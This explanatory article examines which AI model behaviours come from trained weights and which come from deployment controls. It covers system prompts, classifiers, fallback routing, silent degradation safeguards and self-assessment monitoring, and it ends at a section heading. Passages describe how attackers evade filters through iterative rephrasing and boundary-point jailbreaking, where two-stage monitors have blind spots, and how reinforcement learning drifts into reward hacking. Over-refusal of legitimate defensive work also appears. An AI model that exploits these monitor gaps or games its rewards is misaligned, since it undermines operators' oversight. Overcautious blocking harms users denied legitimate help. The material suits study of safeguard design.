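# Weight-level and deployment-level control of AI model behaviour

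## What does it mean for a behaviour to sit in the weights or in the deployment?

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and produces more text. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a training process has adjusted using a very large body of writing. Almost everyone uses these models through a service such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, in which a company (the operator) runs the model on its own machines and adds instructions, checks and access rules. Some of the service's behaviour comes from the weights and some from these additions, and users may not be able to tell which from what they see on the screen.

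Take a refusal. Someone asks a chatbot how a certain toxin works and reads: "Sorry, I cannot help with this matter." Any of four mechanisms could have put that sentence there:

- An input filter, a check that runs before the model does, flagged the question, and the model never received it.
- The model wrote a full answer, and an output filter replaced it with a stock sentence.
- The operator had placed a system prompt in front of the user's message, instructing the model to stay off the subject of poisons, and the model complied.
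- Training had made refusal the model's likely reply to such questions, so it would refuse on anybody's computer.

Operators combine weight-level and deployment-level controls. xAI, the company behind Grok, lists safety training, system prompts and filters as separate safeguards in its safety policy, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

### What a service is made of

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training process then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across an enormous corpus. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet a good assistant. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired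 with good responses, or answers that human raters have compared. The developer then freezes the weights, and ordinary conversations don't change them.

A hosted service keeps the model's weights on the operator's servers and lets users send text to the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model.

A short formula covers most hosted services. Write $x$ for the user's text, $s$ for the system prompt, $\theta$ for the weights, $M_\theta$ for the model with those weights, and $F_{\text{out}}$ for the output filter. If the input filter passes $x$, the service returns

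$$F_{\text{out}}(M_\theta(s, x)).$$

If the input filter stops $x$, the user gets a fixed refusal, an error, or an answer from some other model (fallback routing).

In real services, the parts of this chain affect one another. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same chain, from the user interface through prompt engineering and the model to the output, and adds that a robustness test has to account for these interactions. For example, in the defence that *Safety Context Injection* (2026) proposes, a separate guard model first reads the user's text and either blocks it or attaches a short safety report, which becomes part of what $M_\theta$ reads.

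The formula also hides the fact that $M_\theta$ is random: the same input can produce different replies. Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, write out the probabilities for a model paired with a guard that reads each finished answer. Let $p(y|x)$ be the probability that the model writes $y$, let $g(x,y)$ be the probability that the guard rates the exchange safe, and let $y_r$ be the stock refusal that replaces unsafe answers. It follows from their equations that

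$$P(\text{user sees } y_r) = p(y_r|x)\,g(x,y_r) + \sum_y p(y|x)\,\bigl(1-g(x,y)\bigr).$$

Suppose a model writes the stock refusal in 30 attempts out of 100, and a guard lets those through but replaces half of the other 70 responses with the same refusal. The user sees 65 identical refusals, of which the model wrote 30 and the guard imposed 35. If the guard is switched off, only the model's 30 remain.

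A behaviour is weight-level if it remains when someone runs $M_\theta$ alone, without the operator's prompts, filters or routing, and deployment-level if it disappears.

The test classifies behaviours, and it can misdescribe a single event. For example, a filter may block a question that the model would have refused anyway. The filter caused that refusal, but refusing such questions is still a weight-level behaviour, so the model would still refuse if the filter were removed. A model tested "alone" still needs an input and a rule for picking tokens, but the tester chooses them rather than the operator.

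### Borderline cases

System prompts are the most common source of confusion. A system prompt is a deployment-level control because the operator writes it and can delete it in a moment. But it enters $M_\theta$ along with the rest of the input, and it works only because fine-tuning taught the model to follow instructions in that position. Someone who copies the weights therefore gets the model's readiness to follow such instructions, but not the particular instruction, which is part of the deployment. The dependence on training also explains why prompts are a soft control. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, point out that an operator can use a prompt to request a behaviour but can't guarantee it, and that small changes of wording or context can undo the prompt's effect.

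Steering acts on a model's internal computation. As the model processes an input, each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations. An operator can add a fixed offset, called a steering vector, to those numbers on every run to push the output towards or away from some quality. The weights stay the same and the effect disappears without the offset, so steering is a deployment-level control. It is an unusual one because only someone with access to the model's internals can apply it.

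Adapters are harder to classify. A common type, the low-rank adapter (LoRA), keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the layer computes $Wh + BAh$ for an input $h$. Since this equals $(W+BA)h$, an engineer can merge the adapter into the weights and delete the separate file without changing the model's output, except for rounding. So the only sensible rule is to classify an adapter by how it is distributed. It is a deployment-level control while the operator loads it separately, and part of $\theta$ once merged.

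A behaviour can come from training and still sit in the deployment. Alfarra and colleagues trained a "soft prompt" to replace a guard model, which roughly doubles the resources needed to run a small model on a phone. They put 100 learned vectors in front of the user's input and adjusted them until the model with the vectors imitated the model with the guard, including its stock refusals. Across four models of one to three billion parameters, the vectors recovered much of the guard's protection with under 1% more memory and under 10% more computation. They did better than steering vectors and than LoRA adapters with the same number of trainable values. By the subtraction test, the soft prompt belongs to the deployment even though it was trained, because the operator can remove it and get the original model back.

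Sampling settings raise a different problem. At each step the model gives every candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns scores into probabilities with

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. The weights and the input produce the scores, and the operator picks $T$. Suppose a token that opens a refusal beats its only rival by odds of 9 to 1 at $T=1$. At $T=0.5$ the odds are 81 to 1, and at zero the software simply takes the top token every time. A mild tendency in the weights can look like a fixed rule in the product, with no further training.

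*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much refusals vary with sampling settings. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each request was run 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds (a seed fixes the sequence of random draws), and another model labelled every reply as refusal, partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests changed label at least once. At temperature zero, where the seed should make no difference, 5 to 12% still changed, so some of the variation is noise in the labelling or in the hardware's arithmetic. At temperature one, roughly 13 to 24% changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model Larsen examined most closely, replies to requests for copyrighted text were far less stable than replies to any other kind of request, while replies to requests about self-harm hardly changed.

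These models are small, and the size of the effect may not carry over to the largest ones, but the same division between weights and deployment applies. The weights determine the probability of refusing for a given input and temperature, and the deployment sets the temperature. A single reply is only one sample, so it is weak evidence about either the weights or the temperature.

### Four degrees of outside access

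Whether anyone can carry out the subtraction depends on what the operator lets them touch. Outsiders have one of roughly four degrees of access:

| Degree | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Chat only | Type messages and read replies, with the operator's system prompt and filters in place |
| Control over sampling and message format | Write the system prompt, set the temperature, or supply the opening words of the model's reply (a prefill) |
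| Fine-tuning through a provider's interface | Upload training examples and query the altered model, without seeing its weights |
| Full weights | Run $M_\theta$ alone, read its activations, and change anything |

The literature on audits uses coarser categories. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) separates black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs) from white-box access to the weights and internal activity, and adds "outside-the-box" access to documents, data and details of the deployment. Published system prompts are an example of outside-the-box access, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, the developer of Claude, with publishing them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts a grey-box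 level between black-box and white-box access, which includes adjustable sampling, token probabilities and fine-tuning on custom data.

The public has been losing access to the controls in the middle of the table. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a prefilled reply now produces an error, and developers should leave out temperature and the related sampling settings. They can still write their own system prompts. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers won't be able to start new jobs either. Outsiders who could once have probed a leading closed model by fine-tuning it will increasingly have to choose between prompting the finished service and studying an open-weight model.

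### Why the location matters

Where a behaviour sits determines who can change it. A business that builds on another company's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, can't retrain that model. *Safety Context Injection* works within this constraint, so its defence wraps the model. The model's operator has more options, of which external filters are the convenient one because, as Ramnauth and colleagues note, they are modular and easy to update. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the wrapping.

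Where a behaviour sits also determines whether it is copied with the model. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained behaviour, but filters and system prompts stay on the operator's server. The political censorship of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, is partly in the weights and partly in the deployment, so a downloaded copy keeps only part of it.

The distinction between weights and deployment also determines what a test result describes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Charnock and colleagues warn that testing the commercial product can mislead because guardrails in the deployment may hide what the model is able to do. These positions don't conflict. An audit of the product measures $F_{\text{out}}(M_\theta(s,x))$,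 which is the right thing to measure if the worry is what customers will see next week, but not if the worry is what happens after someone steals the weights or finds a way past the filter.

A related dispute concerns where safety measures belong. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts several of their points but rejects the blanket claim, arguing that some interventions make sense in the model and others in the system around it. The reply seems right, if only because of open-weight releases. Once the weights are public, the developer can't control which filters other people run on their own machines, so any protection it wants to ship has to be in the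 weights.

### Can anyone see the boundary from outside?

All of this would be of limited practical use if outsiders had no way of telling the two levels apart. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, says that for closed models they don't. The claim comes from a broader taxonomy of popular errors: that language models are just autocomplete, that they give the average of the internet, that they only replay their training data, that they remember everything about a user (or nothing), that fine-tuning is a removable filter over a neutral core, and that they think as people do (or understand nothing at all). Lin traces the errors to four distinctions that people blur:

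- between the training objective and the deployed system;
- between the distribution a model has learned and any one sample from it;
- between memory in the weights, in the current conversation and in outside storage;
- between competence at tasks and agency.

Lin argues that fine-tuning changes the same weights that carry the model's knowledge, so people are wrong to picture the resulting refusals and politeness as a layer that an engineer could remove. Removing them would not reveal an unbiased model either, because the pretrained model had already absorbed the norms and omissions of its data. Detachable filters do exist, but they are separate software. Lin proposes comparing a model before and after fine-tuning while holding the external filters fixed. This reverses the subtraction test, because it changes the weights and keeps the filters.

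Researchers can make such comparisons with DeepSeek-R1 because its weights are public. Lin writes that for closed models, the boundary between weight-level behaviour and external filtering is "empirically opaque". The paper offers no experiment to support this claim, so the claim is best read as a hypothesis.

A developer using Anthropic's API can separate some deployment-level refusals from the rest by reading a field in the response. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds of refusal, each with a different format. When a safety classifier stops a reply, the response carries a machine-readable refusal code. When a request fails an input check, the developer gets an error. When the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds that a classifier refusal normally includes the policy area concerned, and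 that only classifier refusals can send the request on to a substitute model.

But the operator supplies that field, and an outsider has to trust the operator to report it accurately. The labels also leave many cases unclassified. For example, a refusal that follows instructions in the system prompt and a refusal that results from training both appear as ordinary text.

A proof by Alfarra and colleagues gives some support to a narrower version of Lin's claim. If two systems' replies to a prompt differ by a total variation distance $D$ (half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each reply), then the average of any score between −1 and 1 computed from the reply differs between them by at most $2D$. Their soft prompt is meant to bring $D$ close to zero between a filtered model and an unfiltered one that has learned to imitate it. If the imitation were perfect for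 every prompt, nobody could tell the two systems apart by reading their replies. An outsider would need other evidence, such as response times, the operator's labels or control over inputs that ordinary users never touch.

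## How do filters, prompts, routing and access rules change what users see?

Suppose a security engineer uploads a compiled program, without its source code, and asks Claude Fable 5.1 to find a way to break into it. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 publicly in September 2026, and the model itself is very good at exploiting software flaws. But the answer will usually come from an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. An account check, filters and a system prompt all apply before the engineer gets that answer, and the conversation may be examined later as part of monitoring.

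### One request, step by step

The service first checks what the account may use. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone and reserves a less restricted version for people and organisations it has vetted. Access rules can also withdraw a model entirely without changing its weights. According to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, Anthropic suspended access to two earlier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive.

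An account setting can also switch off later checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a flag, meant only for internal use, that disabled the biological-weapons filters and the logging on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million unfiltered exchanges there between May 2025 and April 2026.

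An account check barely delays a message, but it restricts legitimate users who lack the right credentials, possibly including the engineer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a cyber filter with two parts. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, screens all traffic and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the escalated traffic, and the filter uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation.

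The point of this arrangement is to save money and avoid needless refusals. If the probe costs $c_1$ per exchange, the language model costs $c_2$, and the probe escalates a share $q$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$c_1 + q\,c_2.$$

If the probe uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the language model uses 50, and the probe escalates 4% of exchanges, the average is 3 units, compared with 50 if the language model checked everything. The probe can also be set to flag exchanges more readily because, as Anthropic explains of this two-stage design, a flag leads to a closer look rather than a refusal. If the probe escalates 4% of harmless exchanges and the language model wrongly blocks one in 40 of those, 0.1% of harmless exchanges are blocked. The weakness is that the language model never examines harmful exchanges the probe misses.

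How long a filter takes depends heavily on where it runs. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) found that calls to Microsoft's hosted content filter took between one and just over two seconds on average, most of it network time. A small filter on their own hardware, processing texts in batches, took about a hundredth of a second per text.

If no filter blocks a request, the model reads it after the operator's system prompt. To measure the effect of its own system prompt, Anthropic switched off the production filters and sent harmful requests in seven languages to the same weights, once through the API with no system prompt and once through claude.ai, its consumer service, which adds one. Anthropic reports that the share of harmless replies was 94.67% through the API and 99.53% through claude.ai, so harmful replies fell from about 53 in 1,000 to about 5.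 Refusals of sensitive but legitimate requests rose from zero to 0.34%.

The system prompt's effect is large enough to change which model looks safer. Without it, Fable 5.1 did worse on the harmful requests than Claude Opus 5, which scored 96.34%, but on claude.ai it did better, scoring 99.53% to Opus 5's 98.54%. In many of its failures without the prompt, Fable 5.1 refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. In one case, it declined to name a drug dose and then explained how to make the injection safer. Anthropic graded such replies strictly, so the 53 in 1,000 includes some that discouraged drug use.

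Operators also use the system prompt to patch weaknesses that they haven't yet trained away. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June versions of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the new weights handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic mostly dealt with this by editing the claude.ai prompt, and left fixing the weights to future releases. Developers who used the same model through the API without that prompt didn't get the patch.

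### What happens when a filter fires

The engineer's request trips the filter, and what happens next depends on how the engineer reached the model. Under the rules Anthropic set out when it launched Fable 5, a request made in the web, desktop or mobile apps goes automatically to the most recent Opus model, which can give a somewhat weaker answer, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. In the main developer interface, the service blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the developer has opted in to automatic fallback. Some other Claude products always fall back, and developers can't turn this off.

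Anthropic knew at launch that Fable 5's filter would raise false alarms. It wrote that it had put robustness and coverage first in order to release the model sooner, and would work on precision afterwards. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relays a complaint from Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. In Famulare's copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of nearly every session, including one in which the only message was "hello!" This is one user's report, and the filter may have reacted to text that Famulare never typed, because Claude Code adds its own instructions to the user's messages.

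External measurements of these errors quickly become outdated. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 on harmless exam questions, with Opus 4.8 as a control, and opens by warning that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model. A published false-alarm rate therefore applies to the product only as it was when tested.

### Where to put the filter

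An operator who wants to stop harmful answers can check the question, the answer or both. Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and the interpretability company Goodfire compared these options by what the user would have seen. Their main test used 1,250 single-message conversations that trained annotators wrote to cover sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each message with no system prompt and no external filter. People then labelled the questions and answers for harm and the answers for relevance, and the team worked out what each arrangement of Microsoft's filter would have let through.

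A reply counted as useful if the user saw it and it was harmless and relevant. A refusal could qualify if it addressed what the user had asked, but a stock block message could not.

| Arrangement | Useful replies shown | Harmful replies shown |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.0% | 3.68% |
| Filter on the question only | 47.8% | 1.28% |
| Filter on the answer only | 85.7% | 2.40% |
| Filter on both | 45.8% | 0.96% |
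| Filter on the answer, with rewriting | 95.0% | 2.40% |

Filtering the question cut usefulness almost in half. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because a modern model already handles most harmful questions safely, so a filter on the question blocks many answers that would have been fine. A filter on the answer only has to block the unsafe ones.

An operator who already filters answers and adds a filter on questions stops 18 more harmful replies out of 1,250 but loses 498 useful ones, or about 28 useful replies for each harmful one. That loss is not worth accepting to block rude jokes, but it may be worth it to block instructions on growing a pathogen. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend first setting a limit on harmful replies, then choosing the most useful arrangement that stays under it.

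The ordering held in a second test with 5,654 public prompts, GPT-5 and a different filter, although the gaps were much smaller. Filtering answers left 92.6% of replies useful, compared with 84.3% for filtering questions and 83.2% for filtering both. The main benchmark contains far more harmful prompts than ordinary traffic does, so its percentages don't predict what a typical user would see. AI graders, not people, scored the second test. Both tests also cover only single messages, not longer conversations.

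Filtering answers has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Chat services normally show text as the model writes it, so an output filter must either delay the text until it has checked it or retract words that the user has begun to read, as some Chinese chatbots do. When a model acts as an agent, sending emails or running commands, a check on its final answer may come too late to prevent harm.

The last row of the table covers rewriting, an alternative to blocking. When the filter flagged an answer, a small model, Qwen3-4B, rewrote it, and the filter checked the new version once. If the filter flagged that too, the user got a block message. Rewriting cut the share of blocked conversations from 9.6% to 0.24%, and human reviewers judged all 117 rewritten answers safe and relevant. The 30 harmful answers that the filter had missed were never rewritten, so the share of harmful replies stayed at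 2.40%.

In this arrangement, some users read text that their chosen model didn't write. Among 109 rewrites examined, the substantive ones averaged 248 words, down from 382, and the refusals averaged 61, down from 326. Some replies on subjects close to self-harm lost their information about crisis services. The extra delay depended mostly on how the system sorted flagged answers by intent and subject before rewriting them. Sorting and rewriting together took an average of 13.8 seconds when language models did the sorting and 0.47 seconds when small probes did.

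### One model released under two names

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so the differences in their behaviour come from how Anthropic deploys them. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to the general public with filters on high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and relaxes some of those filters in Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. At the release in September, biologists could apply for access through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos 5.1 to a similar programme for security professionals. Any Claude Enterprise customer could also use Mythos 5.1 through Claude Security, but that product only scans code for flaws and suggests patches for people to review.

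The cyber filter is meant to block tasks that help attackers more than defenders. It lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, since defenders usually have the source. It blocks the same search on a compiled program, because attackers more often have to work without the source. Anthropic accepts that this also blocks some innocent users, such as the engineer with the compiled program.

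With the filters off, the shared weights wrote a complete working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. With the filters on, the classifiers fired consistently on every cyber capability test that Anthropic ran, and the requests went to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic therefore reports that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. A cyber score for Fable 5.1 with the filters on mostly measures Opus 4.8, so it doesn't show that Fable 5.1's own weights can't write exploits.

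The same is true of several other behaviours that a Fable 5.1 user might attribute to the model, including its false alarms on defensive code and its 99.53% score on harmful requests. Someone who stole the weights would get a model with the exploit-writing ability and the 94.67% score.

When Anthropic ran about 720 simulated conversations against Fable 5.1 with all its filters and fallbacks working, behaviour got slightly worse on several measures of alignment. This is a side effect of fallback, because when a filter fires, the conversation passes to an older model that is a little more willing to go along with misuse. The older model is also less able to help with anything dangerous, so fallback may still be worthwhile, but the scores reflect a model's willingness to assist misuse more than how dangerous its help would be.

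The name "Mythos 5.1" can refer to different systems that use the same weights. Anthropic turns the safeguards off when it tests "Mythos 5.1" for cyber ability. In the simulated conversations, the model ran with every classifier except the cyber ones, and a block ended the conversation instead of switching to another model.

Security professionals have complained about such restrictions. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's Talos security group, that restrictive models slow defenders down during an incident, while attackers work without such limits. Anthropic has partly addressed this complaint with Fable 5.1, which blocks far less defensive work, such as patching and incident response, than Fable 5 did at launch. It still blocks more than Opus 5 does, and Anthropic says it deliberately chose a wider safety margin because the new weights are more capable.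 Defenders using Fable 5.1 have to accept that some legitimate work will be blocked or go through verification.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

In all these cases the user can find out that something has happened, but for two days in June 2026 one of Fable 5's safeguards worked differently. In its launch announcement on 9 June, Anthropic described filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), and promised to tell users whenever one caused a fallback. The system card described another safeguard, against using Fable 5 to develop frontier language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from 10 June, reproduces the system card's original passage in full.

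According to that passage, Fable 5 would still answer a request for help with, say, a pretraining pipeline or the design of AI chips, but the service would make the answer less effective through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". The request would not go to another model, and the user would see no notice. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning produces add-ons such as LoRA adapters, which an operator can load for only some requests. Anthropic gave these methods as examples and didn't specify which it used when. It expected the interventions to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

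All of this happened at the deployment level, since the same weights performed at full capability on other requests. But from the outside it would have looked like a limit of the model. A researcher comparing Fable 5 with a rival on machine-learning engineering could have measured the effect of the intervention and reported it as a lack of skill.

Anthropic wanted to restrict this work because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equal safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical restriction would also bind the people most willing to ignore the terms. The passage gave no reason for hiding the restriction. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* offers a plausible one, that a visible block helps attackers. The UK AI Security Institute had published a method called boundary-point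 jailbreaking, which changes a prompt step by step according to whether the filter flags it. A slightly worse answer gives an attacker using this method much less information than a visible block does.

A further objection in the essay is that if silence protects better, Anthropic should have wanted it most for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where it chose visible fallback. Readers disagreed about whether silence would work. One argued that a well-funded rival would soon learn to recognise the degraded answers, and that only ordinary users would stay fooled. Another replied that somebody who had never seen Fable 5 at full strength would have little to compare those answers with.

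The loss of error reports seems the most serious of the essay's other objections. Users can report a false alarm only if they know about it, and such reports had helped Anthropic improve earlier filters. Anthropic could also have widened a silent filter without outsiders noticing. The uncertainty affected far more than 0.03% of traffic, because much AI safety research uses the same techniques as frontier development. Researchers who couldn't tell whether the safeguard covered their work became reluctant to use the model at all. The essay also objects more broadly that a company was deciding alone who could use its best model to build competing ones, an objection that applies equally to a visible restriction.

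On 11 June Anthropic gave way and replaced the invisible design, which it called the wrong trade-off, with a fallback to Opus 4.8 that users can see. It recorded the change in a revised system card but kept the restriction on frontier development and the reasons for it. The visible version seems to catch more innocent requests. One commenter under the essay, linking to Anthropic's announcement, said it had a much higher rate of false alarms. The same person had already been moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, and said the model's work was good enough that they wouldn't have noticed the switch without the message.

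Anthropic's Usage Policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, allows the company to "block or modify model outputs" when an input breaks the rules. Users rely on Anthropic to tell them when it does this.

### Monitoring after the reply

Some safeguards leave the reply unchanged and act on the account later. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) described one that Anthropic had been running since June. After each reply, the service adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

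The method needs little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. While writing a reply, a language model keeps its intermediate results in memory (the KV cache), so the assessment only requires processing the added instruction and writing a few tokens. A separate monitoring model would have to process the whole conversation again. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, puts the extra computation at under 2%, compared with nearly a quarter for some separate monitors. Users don't see the instruction or the assessment, and neither becomes part of the rest of their conversation.

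On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures sound better than they are if misuse is rare. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is a true target, and that the published rates hold for true targets. Of 100,000 conversations, 100 are targets, and the system flags 78 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999. In general, if $r$ is the share of targets, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

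$$\frac{rd}{rd+(1-r)f}=\frac{0.00078}{0.00078+0.00999}\approx 7\%.$$

About 13 of every 14 flagged conversations would be innocent. Raising the detection rate $d$ from 78% to 94% would increase the share of correct flags only to just under 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate $f$ to 0.1% would increase it to 44%. This is why Anthropic stressed precision when it presented a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons, another subject where true cases are rare. In a preliminary test on synthetic data, that classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons questions and raised no false alarms.

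The calculation also assumes that the 78% measures how well self-assessment detects harm, which Anthropic hasn't shown. The figure measures agreement with a stronger classifier rather than with known cases of harm. It therefore can't reveal kinds of misuse that both systems miss, and any misuse that only self-assessment catches counts as a false alarm.

A flag that is right 7% of the time would be useless for blocking people, but it can still help investigators decide where to look. 凤凰网 reports that each night Anthropic groups the day's flags by organisation and passes accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety team. If false alarms were random, an innocent account with 100 conversations would have less than a 0.4% chance of collecting five or more flags, while an account with ten true targets among its 100 conversations would have about a 99% chance. In practice, false alarms are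 not random, because a hospital or a security firm will set off the same one repeatedly, so a person still has to read the cases.

According to the same report, one investigation that used this grouping found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer. Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

Some business customers have agreements that prevent Anthropic from keeping their conversations, which makes patterns of misuse across many requests hard to spot. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the company opened a public test of a system that looks for these patterns while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

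O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the same weights both give the answer and judge it. A prompt that fooled Claude once might well fool it again, whereas a small external filter may understand less but is separate from the model that was persuaded to help. One of Anthropic's own tests gives this objection some support. When the company tried self-assessment as a live filter, 凤凰网 reports, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. The report's explanation is that blocking showed attackers which wording had triggered the filter, so they could rephrase and try again, much as in the argument over Fable 5. It is hard to tell from this result how often the model's judgement failed and how often attackers found a way around it. Anthropic uses self-assessment as one layer among several, and O’Shei also expects that in practice it will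 be combined with controls that the model's reasoning can't affect.

Self-assessment, much like a system prompt, depends on both the weights and the deployment. The service adds the instruction, so anyone who runs the weights alone can leave it out, but Anthropic trained Claude to answer it well. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, first wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Anthropic adjusted the weights only on the assessment text, so that Claude wouldn't also learn to imitate the harmful conversations above it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded assessments for correct format and accurate judgements of harm, refusal and urgency. The skill carried over to kinds of misuse that were missing from the training examples. When Anthropic removed all the fraud cases, Claude still caught more than 80% of fraud.

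## How does training put a behaviour into the weights?

Filters and system prompts act on a model that has already learned certain behaviours. After pretraining, developers shape those behaviours mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates written examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) gives the usual order as pretraining, SFT, then RL, and says that RL now generally uses more computing power than pretraining. Developers also repeat this process many times, so a model often trains on text that an earlier model wrote.

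### Imitation and reinforcement

Suppose an example answer has the token $t$ at some position. SFT adjusts the weights to raise $\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave that token. With the temperature at 1, the slope of $\log p_t$ with respect to the score $z_i$ of any candidate token $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_i} = \mathbf{1}[i=t] - p_i,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=t]$ equals 1 for the example's token and 0 for all others. So training pushes the score of the right token up in proportion to $1-p_t$, and each rival down in proportion to its own probability. If the model gave the right token a 1% chance, the push is 0.99, and if it gave it 90%, the push is 0.1. The model changes most where the example surprised it, and an example can teach it a phrase that it would almost never have written unprompted.

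RL can only strengthen what the model already writes at least occasionally. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for how one round of RL changes the probability $\pi(i|Q)$ of answer $i$ to prompt $Q$. Leaving out noise and a correction factor, it is

$$\Delta\pi(i|Q) \approx \eta\,\pi(i|Q)\sum_j \pi(j|Q')\,K_{ij}(Q,Q')\,A_j.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $A_j$ is how far answer $j$ to the training prompt $Q'$ scored above or below average. $K_{ij}(Q,Q')$ measures how strongly an update on that answer affects answer $i$ to prompt $Q$.

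The factor $\pi(i|Q)$ in front means that an answer's probability grows in proportion to how common the answer already is. Suppose a verbal tic appears in 1 answer in 1,000, and each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.5. After five rounds it still appears in fewer than 1% of answers, and someone checking then would probably ignore it. After ten rounds it appears in about 5%, and after twenty in about 77%.

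If the term $K$ is positive between two prompts, rewarding an answer to the first raises the probability of a similar answer to the second, even if nobody ever scored an answer to the second.

RL also leaves the model free to vary anything that the score doesn't penalise. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing program whose trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right. Language models can develop an odd vocabulary in this way. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model trained on creative writing using only a reward model's score came to put the word "galactic" in almost all of its stories, whatever the prompt. Koller (2026) proves more generally, in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, that RL on tasks with checkable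 answers permits unlimited drift in the wording of a model's reasoning, whereas SFT does not.

### The goblin habit

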